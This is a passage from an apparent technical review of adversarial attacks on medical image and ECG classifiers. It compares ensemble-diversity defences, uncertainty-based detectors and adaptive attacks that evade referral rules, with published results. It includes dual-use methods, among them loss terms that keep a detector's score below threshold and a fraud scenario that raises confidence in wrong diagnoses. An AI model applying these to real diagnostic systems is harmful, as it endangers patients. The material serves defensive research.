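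Pretrained networks with the same architecture start from the same parameters, which could explain why they share weaknesses. But pretraining also increased transfer between different architectures on the retinal images and X-rays, so Bortsova and colleagues suspect that the networks also retain features from ImageNet. On the tissue images, where pretraining didn't improve accuracy, it reduced transfer.

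Attacks were also less effective when the perturbations were made on a network trained on different patients from the target's. For randomly initialized networks with the same architecture, this change raised the AUROC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 on retinal images and from 0.41 to 0.67 on tissue images. When the architecture also differed and the attacker had only half as much data, the retinal AUROC was 0.80, close to the 0.86 without an attack.

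The researchers studied an attacker who can't see or query the hospital's model, and they advise developers to rely less on standard components. Their results also apply to ensemble design. Five copies of one pretrained architecture, trained on the same patients, share everything that increased transfer on the retinal images. Mixing architectures, as Stanford's monitor for head CTs does, should help, but the retinal AUROC of 0.24 shows it may not help enough. However, the experiments tested pairs of networks and didn't count how many images fooled a whole ensemble.

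### Making the gradients differ

One way to reduce transfer is to train the members so that different pixel changes increase their losses. *TRS* measures the overlap between models *F* and *G* by the cosine similarity of their loss gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x L_F \cdot \nabla_x L_G}{\lVert\nabla_x L_F\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x L_G\rVert}$$

*S* is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the perpendicular case, a tiny step that raises the loss of *F* as fast as possible has no immediate effect on *G*. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer for an attack that aims at a chosen label. Simplified, the bound is

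$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1-S},$$

where *S* is now the lowest similarity over all inputs, and *C* and *k* are positive constants that depend on the models' error rates, the attack's success on *F*, the budget and the smoothness of the models. Similar gradients therefore guarantee a certain amount of transfer.

Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee low transfer, because a gradient describes a model only in the immediate surroundings of an image. Two models' gradients may be perpendicular at the original scan but similar a short distance away, well within the attacker's budget. Two decision boundaries can even run very close together while being perpendicular almost everywhere. The theory therefore also requires smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the image changes. If the models are smooth and their gradients are perpendicular, the theory gives a low upper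 bound on transfer.

The training method, also called TRS (for "transferability reduced smooth" ensemble), penalises members for having similar gradients and for abrupt changes in those gradients. Its developers report that it clearly outperformed six other ensemble methods against eight white-box attacks on handwritten digits and small everyday photographs.

### Training members on each other's weaknesses

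DVERGE, the method that Yang and colleagues developed, works on the fragile features directly. It starts with two unrelated images, say a cat and a lorry. The training program slightly alters the cat until a hidden layer of member *j* responds almost as it does to the lorry. The picture still looks like a cat, but it now contains the patterns that member *j* associates with lorries. The program then trains the other members to label it "cat". For member *i*, the objective is

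$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_j,\, y_s\big),$$

where *x′ⱼ* is the image altered to mislead member *j* and *yₛ* is the label of the original picture. The members take turns, so each learns to ignore the fragile patterns that the others use.

Ordinary adversarial training makes a network resistant to attacks on itself, which forces it to give up many fragile but useful patterns. A DVERGE member can keep its fragile patterns as long as they differ from those of the other members. DVERGE therefore preserves more accuracy on untampered images than adversarial training does, but it takes almost as long. Training three small networks took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, 11.5 hours with adversarial training, and one hour as an ordinary ensemble.

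In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was much higher with two earlier diversity methods, at 60% to 70% for ADP and more than 80% between one pair of members for GAL. But DVERGE's low rate depended on its settings. In a five-member ensemble trained with the larger image changes that worked best for three members, 79% of the attacks on one member also fooled a particular other member.

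A three-member DVERGE ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered versions of 51.0% of images when the attacker generated the perturbations on ordinary ensembles, with a budget of 0.03. This fell to 23.8% when the attacker used other DVERGE ensembles, which required knowing the training method but not the defended ensemble's parameters.

### One perturbation for every member

Low transfer means that an attack on one member usually fails on the others, but an attack designed for all of them together could still succeed. For example, suppose five versions of the linear mole classifier each give a harmless mole a logit of −2, as before, and have a weight of either +0.005 or −0.005 at each of the 50,176 pixels, with the signs chosen independently. An attack on one member with a budget of 0.02 raises its logit by 5.0. The logits of the other four typically change by only about 0.02, because the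 pixel changes match the signs of their weights only by chance.

The members' gradients are nearly perpendicular and their logits are linear, so they come close to meeting the conditions under which, according to the TRS theory, attacks transfer poorly. But an attacker who knows all five members' weights can follow the majority sign at each pixel, brightening the pixel if at least three weights are positive and darkening it otherwise. Each member's weight has the majority sign at about 69% of the pixels and the opposite sign at 31%. The difference is 37.5%, so the attack shifts each member's logit 37.5% as far as an attack aimed at that member alone would.

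With a budget of 0.02, each logit rises by 1.9, to −0.1. All five members still classify the scan as benign, but with only 53% confidence, so a referral rule would probably flag it. With a budget of 0.04, all five classify it as malignant with 85% confidence and almost no disagreement. The smallest budget that flips the label rises from 0.008 per pixel for one member to 0.021 for all five. This is a real improvement, but quadrupling the number of members would only about double the required budget again.

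Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, in which the attack had access to the whole ensemble, show a similar pattern in real networks.

| Accuracy | Untampered | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 members | 93.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| DVERGE, 3 members | 91.3% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| DVERGE, 8 members | 91.1% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, 3 members | 77.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |

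At a budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of attacks transferred between the three DVERGE members, but an attack on all three left just 2.2% of the images correctly labelled. The researchers had expected limited protection, because DVERGE spreads out the weaknesses without removing them. Adversarial training gave much better protection but lowered accuracy on untampered photographs by about 17 percentage points. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the DVERGE members disagreed enough for a referral rule to catch their errors.

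### Three-member ensembles for heart tracings

Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, measured both accuracy and disagreement in ensembles of three networks. They used single-channel ECGs from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge, in the four classes that Han's group had used, and 12-channel ECGs in nine classes from the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge. They trained the baseline ensemble's networks separately and built the other ensembles with adversarial training, DVERGE or one of two new methods, alone or in some combinations.

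The first new method, decorrelation, trains the networks in sequence. While a new network learns, a linear regression relates its final features to those of an earlier network. If *R*² is the share of the variation in one set of features that the other explains, the training loss includes a penalty of roughly

$$-\log(1-R^2).$$

The penalty is zero when the two sets of features are linearly unrelated and grows without limit as one set becomes predictable from the other. It added about ten minutes to each network's training time of nearly six hours.

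The other new method, Fourier partitioning, gives one network the full signal and each of the other two a different frequency band. This forces those two to use different evidence, but their bands add up to the full signal, so an attacker can put a separate perturbation in each band and add the perturbations together.

The disagreement score *I* is the one defined earlier, rescaled with the lowest and highest values from training:

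$$I_{\text{norm}} = \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

An answer counts as certain if this score is at or below a threshold. Wiedeman and Wang report three measures, each averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

- The correct-certain ratio is the share of certain answers that are right.
- The incorrect-uncertain ratio is the share of wrong answers that are uncertain.
- Uncertainty accuracy is the share of all answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

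They attacked the ensembles with PGD and with the smooth perturbations that Han's group designed for ECGs. At the smallest budget, the three-member baseline was fairly robust. Smooth attacks lowered its accuracy on single-channel recordings from 83.8% to 68.9%, whereas Han's attack had changed 74% of a single network's correct answers. The next table gives the results in percent for a budget five times as large, with PGD in the last three columns.

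| Single-channel, budget 50 | Accuracy, untampered | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, smooth | Correct-certain | Incorrect-uncertain | Uncertainty accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 | 44.2 |
| Partitioned | 86.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 68.3 | 67.7 |
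| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 57.2 | 22.8 | 57.2 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 58.2 | 10.9 | 56.3 |
| DVERGE | 84.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 |

On the 12-channel recordings, which the researchers scaled to run from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.05 gave these results:

| 12-channel, budget 0.05 | Accuracy, untampered | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, smooth | Correct-certain | Incorrect-uncertain | Uncertainty accuracy |
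|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.3 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Decorrelated | 79.7 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Partitioned | 79.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 80.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 65.1 | 61.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 58.4 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 33.6 | 66.2 | 60.0 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 58.1 | 34.0 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 28.7 | 46.8 |
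| DVERGE | 77.9 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 18.3 | 30.0 |

(On the 12-channel data, the adversarially trained ensemble's published PGD and smooth-attack figures are identical at every budget and on every measure, which looks like a copying error.)

Combining decorrelation with partitioning didn't reduce accuracy on untampered recordings, but it barely protected the labels. Its advantage was that the ensemble's members disagreed much more when they were wrong. Adversarial training protected far more labels on the single-channel recordings, with almost no loss of accuracy when used alone. On the 12-channel recordings, it lowered accuracy on untampered inputs by about 22 percentage points, which would rule it out for most hospitals.

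The incorrect-uncertain figures look like detection rates, but they aren't. Averaging the share of wrong answers above each threshold gives the mean disagreement on wrong answers, with scores outside 0 to 1 cut off at those limits. A value of 68.3% is thus a mean score of 0.683 and doesn't mean that the ensemble would refer 68% of its errors. The score is useful only if it is much lower on ordinary correct answers. That mean isn't in the published tables, but it follows from the other measures. With accuracy *a* and mean disagreement *u* on right and wrong answers,

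$$\text{uncertainty accuracy} = a\,(1-u_{\text{right}}) + (1-a)\,u_{\text{wrong}}.$$

Solving for *u*ᵣᵢ𝓰ₕₜ on untampered recordings gives the first column of figures below.

| Mean disagreement score | Right, untampered | Wrong, under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Single-channel, baseline | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Single-channel, decorrelated and partitioned | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 12-channel, baseline | 0.10 | 0.27 |
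| 12-channel, decorrelated and partitioned | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 12-channel, adversarially trained | 0.54 | 0.66 |

With the combined method, members therefore disagreed much more when they misread attacked recordings than when they read ordinary ones correctly. Adversarial training had a similar disagreement score on misread attacked 12-channel recordings, but only because its members disagreed about almost everything. However, the combined method's members also disagreed about twice as much as the baseline's on 12-channel recordings they read correctly, which could mean more unneeded referrals.

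Wiedeman and Wang also simulated referral on a mixture of recordings, half of them untampered and the rest attacked with three budgets. They ranked the recordings by disagreement and assumed that clinicians would read the referred ones correctly. Averaged over all referral rates, the combined method left considerably fewer errors on the 12-channel mixture than any other method. On untampered 12-channel recordings alone, the baseline did slightly better. They did not report a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate.

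### Attacking one member or all three

Comparing the study with its earlier version shows how much the results depend on the attack. In the preprint, Wiedeman and Wang's *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022), the attacker targeted only one member of each ensemble, whereas in the later version the attacker targets all three. Except for DVERGE, each ensemble has the same accuracy on untampered recordings in both versions, so the networks are probably the same.

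| Single-channel accuracy under PGD, budget 50 | Attack on one member | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9% | 2.8% |
| Decorrelated | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Partitioned | 32.1% | 2.6% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.2% | 53.3% |

When the attack targeted one member, the combined method classified almost as many inputs correctly as adversarial training did, and more at larger perturbation budgets. When the attack targeted all three members, the combined method lost nearly all of that protection, while adversarial training lost only five points. The method made the members different enough to stop an attack on one from transferring to the others, but an attacker could still find a perturbation that worked on all three.

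### An attack that ignored disagreement

Wiedeman and Wang used a fairly simple attack on all three members. They targeted one member at a time and moved to the next after each step, because calculating the gradient through the whole ensemble at every step would have taken a lot of computation. With 20 steps, each member was the target six or seven times. They justify this by showing that the average of the members' losses is an upper bound on the ensemble's loss. But raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the loss itself, so a stronger attack may exist.

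The attacker chose each step only to increase a member's error on the true label. The objective didn't include the disagreement score, so the attack was white-box but not adaptive. The wide gap in disagreement therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the referral rule or doesn't try to evade it.

The high disagreement may be partly a side effect of this objective. An attack that only pushes members away from the right label can leave them predicting different wrong ones. Suppose three members each give 0.97 to a different wrong class and 0.01 to each of the other three classes. Their disagreement is 0.98 nats, which a referral rule would easily catch. If all three give 0.97 to the same wrong class, their disagreement is zero. An attacker could aim for zero disagreement by pushing every member towards one chosen wrong label, without calculating the disagreement score. This might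 require a larger budget, and Wiedeman and Wang didn't test it.

A two-class task, such as benign or malignant, has only one wrong label, so members that are all wrong must choose the same one. Members can disagree only if some keep the right answer or if their confidence differs. The high scores on ECG tasks with four and nine classes may therefore not hold for the many medical classifiers with only two classes.

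## What happens when the attacker takes the confidence score into account?

An attacker who knows about the referral rule has to find a change within the budget that makes the diagnosis wrong while the detector's score stays below its threshold. Let *x* be the scan, *y* its true label, *f* the classifier, and *s* a score that rises with suspicion and triggers a referral at τ. The attacker needs a change δ such that

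$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad s(x+\delta)<\tau, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. Wiedeman and Wang's attack on heart tracings pursued only the wrong label.

### Why an attacker can search for a low score

A referral decision is a yes or no. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters it, so the decision alone gives the attacker no direction to move in. The score behind it does. Softmax confidence, entropy, variance and disagreement are all sums, products, exponentials and logarithms of the network's outputs, so they change gradually as the pixels change. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate a gradient for the score as well as for the label, and look for a change that lowers a combined total:

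$$L_{\text{label}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\max\big(s(x+\delta)-\tau,\;0\big)$$

*L*_label is small when the network outputs the wrong label, and λ sets the weight of the score in the search. The second term is zero once the score drops below the threshold, because the attacker gains nothing from lowering it further. Monte Carlo dropout gives a slightly different score on every run, but the attacker can average the scores from many runs.

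The attacker's two aims, a wrong diagnosis and high confidence, conflict only near the boundary between classes, where confidence is low. As the earlier examples showed, a change that pushes every member of the ensemble well into the same wrong class also lowers the uncertainty scores, so an attacker may not need the formula for the score. The size of the change required is what matters in practice.

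### The dropout detector

Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a network's predictions should vary more across dropout runs for an attacked image than for an ordinary one. Their detector sums the variance of each class's probability across the runs and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this detector and nine others from the same period.

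Their own attack has no fixed budget and instead searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. They report the average size of this change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A good detector should force the attacker to make a much larger change.

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Early attacks detected | 96% | not reported |
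| Carlini and Wagner's attack detected, when it ignores the detector | 75% | 95% |
| Average distance when the attack ignores the detector | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
| Average distance when the attack evades the detector | 3.68 | 1.1 |

The 96% figure is for two early attacks, including the one-step method, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of untampered digits. The result looked strong until the attack improved.

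Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade the detector by combining the classifier and the variance score into one function and attacking that, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They attribute this to the score's use of probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single weight could balance the score against the size of the change to the image. For the second attempt, they dropped the variance from the search. They fixed a number of random dropout settings, treated each as a separate network, and looked for a small change to the image that made all of them choose the same wrong label. If enough fixed settings agree, new random ones will probably agree too, and the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

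The changes were larger on the digits than on the photographs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.68 spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels is a change of 0.13 per pixel, which Carlini and Wagner describe as close to what people can perceive. On the photographs, a distance of 1.1 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values is a change of 0.02 per value, the same as the budget in the mole example. These changes were imperceptible, even though they were about five times as large as without the detector.

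Later papers sometimes confuse the results for different datasets. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) attributes the 96% figure to the photographs and describes the changes needed to evade detection as notably large. In the original paper, the 96% figure is for the digits, and only the digits needed nearly visible changes.

Knowing the network's exact parameters made little difference. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different subsets of the digits, built adversarial images against one, and tested them on the other. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% when they allowed a distance of 4.23. An image that fools a network under any dropout setting must fool many slightly different networks, so it tends to fool a separately trained one too.

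For the same reason, they considered dropout the most promising of the ten defences and the only one they hadn't completely broken. It made a white-box attack nearly as hard as an attack on a network the attacker can't see. Separately trained ensembles rely on the same difficulty, which might be enough if adversarial inputs didn't transfer between networks.

The other detectors did worse. Kernel density, which had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on medical images in the tests by Ma's group, didn't work on the CIFAR-10 photographs even against an attacker who ignored it. In 80% of cases, the attacked photograph resembled the training images of its new class more closely than the original resembled those of its own. Detectors that were themselves neural networks added little protection. On the digits, evading two of them took changes only about 10% larger. A statistical test that compared whole batches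 of images didn't detect the strong attack even with all 10,000 test photographs in the batch. However, this test doesn't measure the same thing as USAD, the batch test described earlier.

### Combined defences and diverse ensembles

Combining weak detectors does not necessarily produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He and colleagues, 2017) tested two defences designed as combinations and a third made from three independent detectors, including Feinman's dropout detector. An attacker who took the whole combination into account could still fool each defence with small changes to the input. As with ensembles, each detector adds a term to the attacker's search, and the combination helps only if satisfying one term makes another harder to satisfy.

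Ensembles designed for diversity have had similar problems. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented 13 published defences, including ADP, one of the ensemble-diversity methods that Yang's group compared with DVERGE. ADP trains the models in an ensemble to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, but this doesn't stop an attacker from finding a change to the input that makes them all rank the same wrong class first.

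A more recent design, *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It appeared to resist standard attacks without adversarial training. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-evaluated it later that year and found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had mainly hidden useful gradients from the attack. Attacks adapted to the design removed most of the apparent robustness.

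All three studies used everyday images and mainly measured whether the attack changed the label or triggered the detector. They don't report how many cases a hospital's referral rule would have caught.

### Detectors of medical attacks

Ma's group found attacked medical images unusually easy to detect from a network's internal features. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Yao, He and colleagues investigated why, and whether an attacker could avoid detection. They published a conference version in 2021. Their longer study, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), adds brain scans and more attacks.

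Their explanation starts with the last layer of a two-class network. This layer multiplies each internal feature *z*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ₀ for class 0 and a weight *w*ᵢ₁ for class 1, and adds up the products to obtain the two logits. Suppose the attacker wants class 1, which currently has probability *p*₁, and so tries to reduce the loss *J* = −ln *p*₁. The gradient of the loss with respect to the feature is

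$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)\,(w_{i0}-w_{i1}).$$

The first factor is always positive and the weights don't change during the attack, so the sign stays the same at every step. If *w*ᵢ₁ is the larger weight, each step pushes *z*ᵢ up; otherwise, each step pushes it down. After many steps, the features can lie far outside the range seen in real patients. With more than two classes, the argument holds only for features whose weight is largest for the attacker's chosen class.

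This applies to everyday photographs too, so it can't explain why medical attacks are easier to detect. To find out why, Yao and colleagues measured how far an attack could move the features if that was its only goal. With a budget of 1/256, the attack raised the average activation in a late layer from 0.375 to 2.048 on photographs of the retina, but only from 0.190 to 0.264 on CIFAR-10. Image size may account for part of this difference, because an attack is stronger when it can change more pixels and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. The later study also compared medical images with ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and again found the medical features easier to move.

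Features that are easy to push out of the normal range are also easy to push back into it. The attack by Yao's group, called the hierarchical feature constraint, first describes where the features of genuine images with the desired label usually lie, using one or more clusters per layer. It then adds a penalty for straying from the most likely cluster:

$$J_{\text{HFC}}=\sum_{l}\frac{\lambda_l}{2}\,\big(f_l(x)-\mu_l\big)^{\!\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,\big(f_l(x)-\mu_l\big)$$

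For layer *l*, *f*ₗ(*x*) is the image's features, μₗ and Σₗ are the centre and spread of the cluster, and λₗ is the layer's weight. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. The attacker minimises this penalty together with the ordinary loss.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier's parameters but nothing about the detector. The attacker therefore had less information than Carlini and Wagner's, and relied on a guess that any detector would check for abnormal features. The next table gives the detectors' AUROCs against PGD with a budget of 1/256, without and with the penalty.

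| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.62 |
| Distance from the average features | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| Local dimensionality | 1.00 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.49 |
| Support vector machine trained on attacks | 1.00 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.76 |
| Neural network trained on attacks | 1.00 → 0.59 | 1.00 → 0.34 | not reported |
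| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.26 | 1.00 → 0.44 |

The attack still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of chest X-rays and all brain scans. When Yao and colleagues allowed false alarms on 10% of untampered images, no detector in the table caught more than 52% of the attacks, and 11 of the 17 combinations of detector and dataset caught fewer than 10%. Dropout caught no attacks on the retinal images or X-rays, and 1.5% of those on the brain scans.

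Dropout is the closest method to an ensemble in these tests, and it was unreliable even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade detection. It did no better than chance against ordinary PGD on chest X-rays, but had an AUROC of 0.98 against an attack with a different loss. The dropout detector here measured the variance of the logits, whereas Carlini and Wagner tested one that used probabilities.

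An AUROC near zero means that attacked images look more normal than genuine ones, so a detector that also flagged suspiciously typical images could catch them. The attacker can avoid this by stopping earlier. Carlini and Wagner did so when they evaded the kernel density detector on digits, using a penalty that fell to zero once an image looked more typical than half of the training images.

Yao's group also compared their general attack with attacks on particular detectors. On retinal images, an attack designed to fool the kernel density detector lowered its AUROC to 0.52, compared with 0.74 under the general attack. But the same targeted attack left the neural-network detector at 0.95, while the general attack lowered it to 0.60. Using several detectors would protect a hospital well from an attacker who prepared for only one of them, but these detectors all depend on the same assumption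 about abnormal features, so an attack on that assumption weakens them all.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the attacker knew only the classifier's architecture and had to develop the attack on a substitute model. With a perturbation limit of 4/256, it changed 68% of retinal diagnoses, compared with 83% for the version not designed to evade detection. But the neural-network detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.44, so many of the successful attacks would have gone undetected.

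Retraining might make some of the detectors effective again. The two that learned from examples of attacks were trained only on ordinary ones, and a defender who knew about the new attack could add it to the training data. The attacker could then adapt again. The brain result is also less precise than it looks, because only about 75 scans remained for the test after the researchers set aside training data and discarded misclassified scans.

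### Corrupting the confidence and leaving the diagnosis alone

An attacker can also disrupt referral without changing any label. If the network already misclassifies a scan but has low confidence, the referral rule will catch the error. Raising the confidence above the referral threshold makes the error a silent failure. The dishonest clinic in the earlier fraud scenario might look for harmless moles that the insurer's model already labels malignant with 60% confidence, and alter the photographs just enough to raise that confidence above the threshold.

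Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. The attack shrinks any change to the input that would flip the label until the label stays the same. Accuracy stays the same too, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy would see nothing unusual. The attacker has to know which answers are wrong, or have another model that can guess well.

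The test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with single networks and ensembles of the same architecture. The table gives the AURC for a white-box attack at two budgets. Referring cases at random would give an AURC between 0.22 and 0.24 in this test. For an error rate *r*, the worst possible AURC is *r*(1 + ln(1/*r*)), which occurs when every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one.

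| | Accuracy | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 77.2% | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.57 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 77.6% | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 77.8% | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 | 0.56 |

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that ensembles are more resilient than a single network and that larger ensembles are more resilient still. This helps at the smaller attack budget, 0.0005, where referring cases by an ensemble's confidence still works better than chance, while using the single network's confidence works worse than chance. But 0.0005 is only about an eighth of one brightness level, too small a change to store in an ordinary image file with 256 levels. At 0.005, just over one level, the ensembles' confidence scores are nearly as misleading as they could be.

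The ensemble did better against an attacker who lacked access to its parameters. At a budget of 0.005, a single network's AURC rose to 0.437 when the attacker practised on ten networks with the same architecture. For an ensemble of five, AURC rose to 0.279 when the attacker practised on an ensemble of the same architecture, and to 0.182 when the attacker could practise only on other architectures. In the last case, referral was still slightly better than chance.

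Dropout offered little protection from white-box attacks, even those that didn't target dropout. With the larger budget, the most damaging attack on a dropout network was often one that only manipulated the softmax score of a single run without dropout, so keeping the choice of uncertainty score secret would not have helped. On one network with 30 dropout runs, the softmax attack raised the AURC from 0.095 to 0.623, while an attack on the dropout score itself raised it to 0.588.

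### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Ledda's group calls an attack that lowers a model's uncertainty an overconfidence attack and one that raises it an underconfidence attack, whether or not the prediction is right. They tested only overconfidence attacks, using CIFAR-10 photographs, ensembles of five networks and several forms of dropout. Their most effective version pushed all the members towards the class the model already favoured.

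Ensembles did worst when the attacker took the confidence score into account. With a budget of 8/255, the attacks lowered the variance among an ensemble's members to about 0.000001, compared with about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues call this weakness surprising and suggest that more members might help. One plausible reason is that the ensemble's five members are fixed, so the attacker can calculate how a change to the scan affects each one. A dropout network uses new random settings when it reads the scan, so the change has to work on settings the attacker never tried.

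This conflicts with Galil and El-Yaniv less than it seems to. They compared ensembles with single networks, whereas Ledda's group compared ensembles with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested dropout, but on different architectures from their ensembles, so their results can't show whether ensembles or dropout is stronger. The hundredfold difference in variance may also matter little in practice, because neither value would have triggered an alarm at the 0.02 threshold of the dropout detector in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

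Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 familiar photographs with 900 from a dataset the models hadn't trained on. Without an attack, the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar photographs, as they should be. When the researchers attacked the unfamiliar photographs with larger budgets, the models were more uncertain about the familiar ones instead, so a referral rule would have referred those first.

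They also attacked networks that outline objects in a photograph, a task similar to outlining a tumour. These networks give an uncertainty for every pixel, usually highest along an object's edge. Directly minimising the variance left much of the uncertainty at the edges. Pushing every pixel's prediction towards the most common class, usually "background", removed it almost everywhere. On a scan, the equivalent would be a map showing no tumour and almost no uncertainty, although the researchers didn't test medical images.

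### Images that the model should refuse

A diagnostic model sometimes receives a scan that it has no correct label for, such as one showing a type of lesion absent from its training data. Any answer is then wrong, so an attacker only has to make the model confident. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tried this with models trained to recognise animals and vehicles. They gave the models photographs of house numbers and counted how many were rejected because the model's confidence was below 0.9.

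| House numbers rejected | No attack | Budget 0.016 | Budget 0.031 | Budget 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 53% | 39% or 43% | 59% | 76% |
| Ensemble trained on attacked images | 98% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Single network using distance from class centres (DUQ) | 100% | 72% | 13% | 4% |
| Single network with a Gaussian process (SNGP) | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

(The paper gives two figures for the ordinary ensemble at the smallest budget. The third and fourth rows are methods meant to recognise unfamiliar images without the cost of an ensemble.)

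The ordinary ensemble accepted almost half of the unaltered house numbers as animals or vehicles. The smallest attack made it accept more, but larger ones made it accept fewer than it had without an attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best attack budget differs between datasets. A likelier explanation is that the attack was weak, since a single large step can easily overshoot. They say they used a single step against the ensembles to match how they had trained some of them, though their captions give ten steps for every method. A weak attack is also likelier in the X-ray test by Gabriel and Yusuf, where a larger budget again did less harm.

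In a second pair of datasets, models trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters. The ordinary ensemble's rejection rate fell at every budget, from 44% without an attack to 21% with the largest. Its apparent resistance on the house numbers is therefore unreliable.

### Missed referrals and a flooded queue

In a clinic, an overconfidence attack on a misread scan prevents a referral that should have happened, so the clinician never sees the case and nothing looks unusual. An underconfidence attack sends correct readings to the clinician, who has to check scans that the model could have handled. If it affects many scans, the hospital may run out of reading time, raise the threshold for referral, or stop using the model. Yao and colleagues mention competition between software vendors and public distrust as possible motives for attacks on medical AI, and an underconfidence attack would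 serve either.

Flooding the queue can also require a much smaller change than getting a wrong diagnosis accepted. In the linear mole example, the classifier labels a harmless mole benign with 88% confidence, and the system refers anything below 85%. A change of about 0.001 per pixel is enough to cause a referral. To get the mole accepted as malignant, the attacker has to push the classifier to 85% confidence in that label, which takes a change of about 0.015 per pixel, or 14 times as much. The ratio depends on the initial confidence, and for a mole labeled benign with 99% confidence it is only about two.

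A surge in referrals is easier to notice, since a hospital that records its referral rate will see it rise. The hospital may not recognise the rise as an attack, because unfamiliar images can have the same effect, as they did on the thyroid ensemble that Sadib's group tested. There is little evidence on attacks that deliberately lower confidence. Ledda and colleagues left underconfidence attacks to future work, and Galil and El-Yaniv lowered confidence in right answers only while also raising it in wrong ones, so their AURCs don't separate the two effects.

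### Large changes, full access and everyday photographs

Some of these attacks, mainly those on handwritten digits, needed large changes, which makes them weaker evidence against uncertainty scores. But the dropout detector on CIFAR-10 photographs failed against changes too small to see, and the medical detectors failed at a budget of 1/256, roughly one brightness level.

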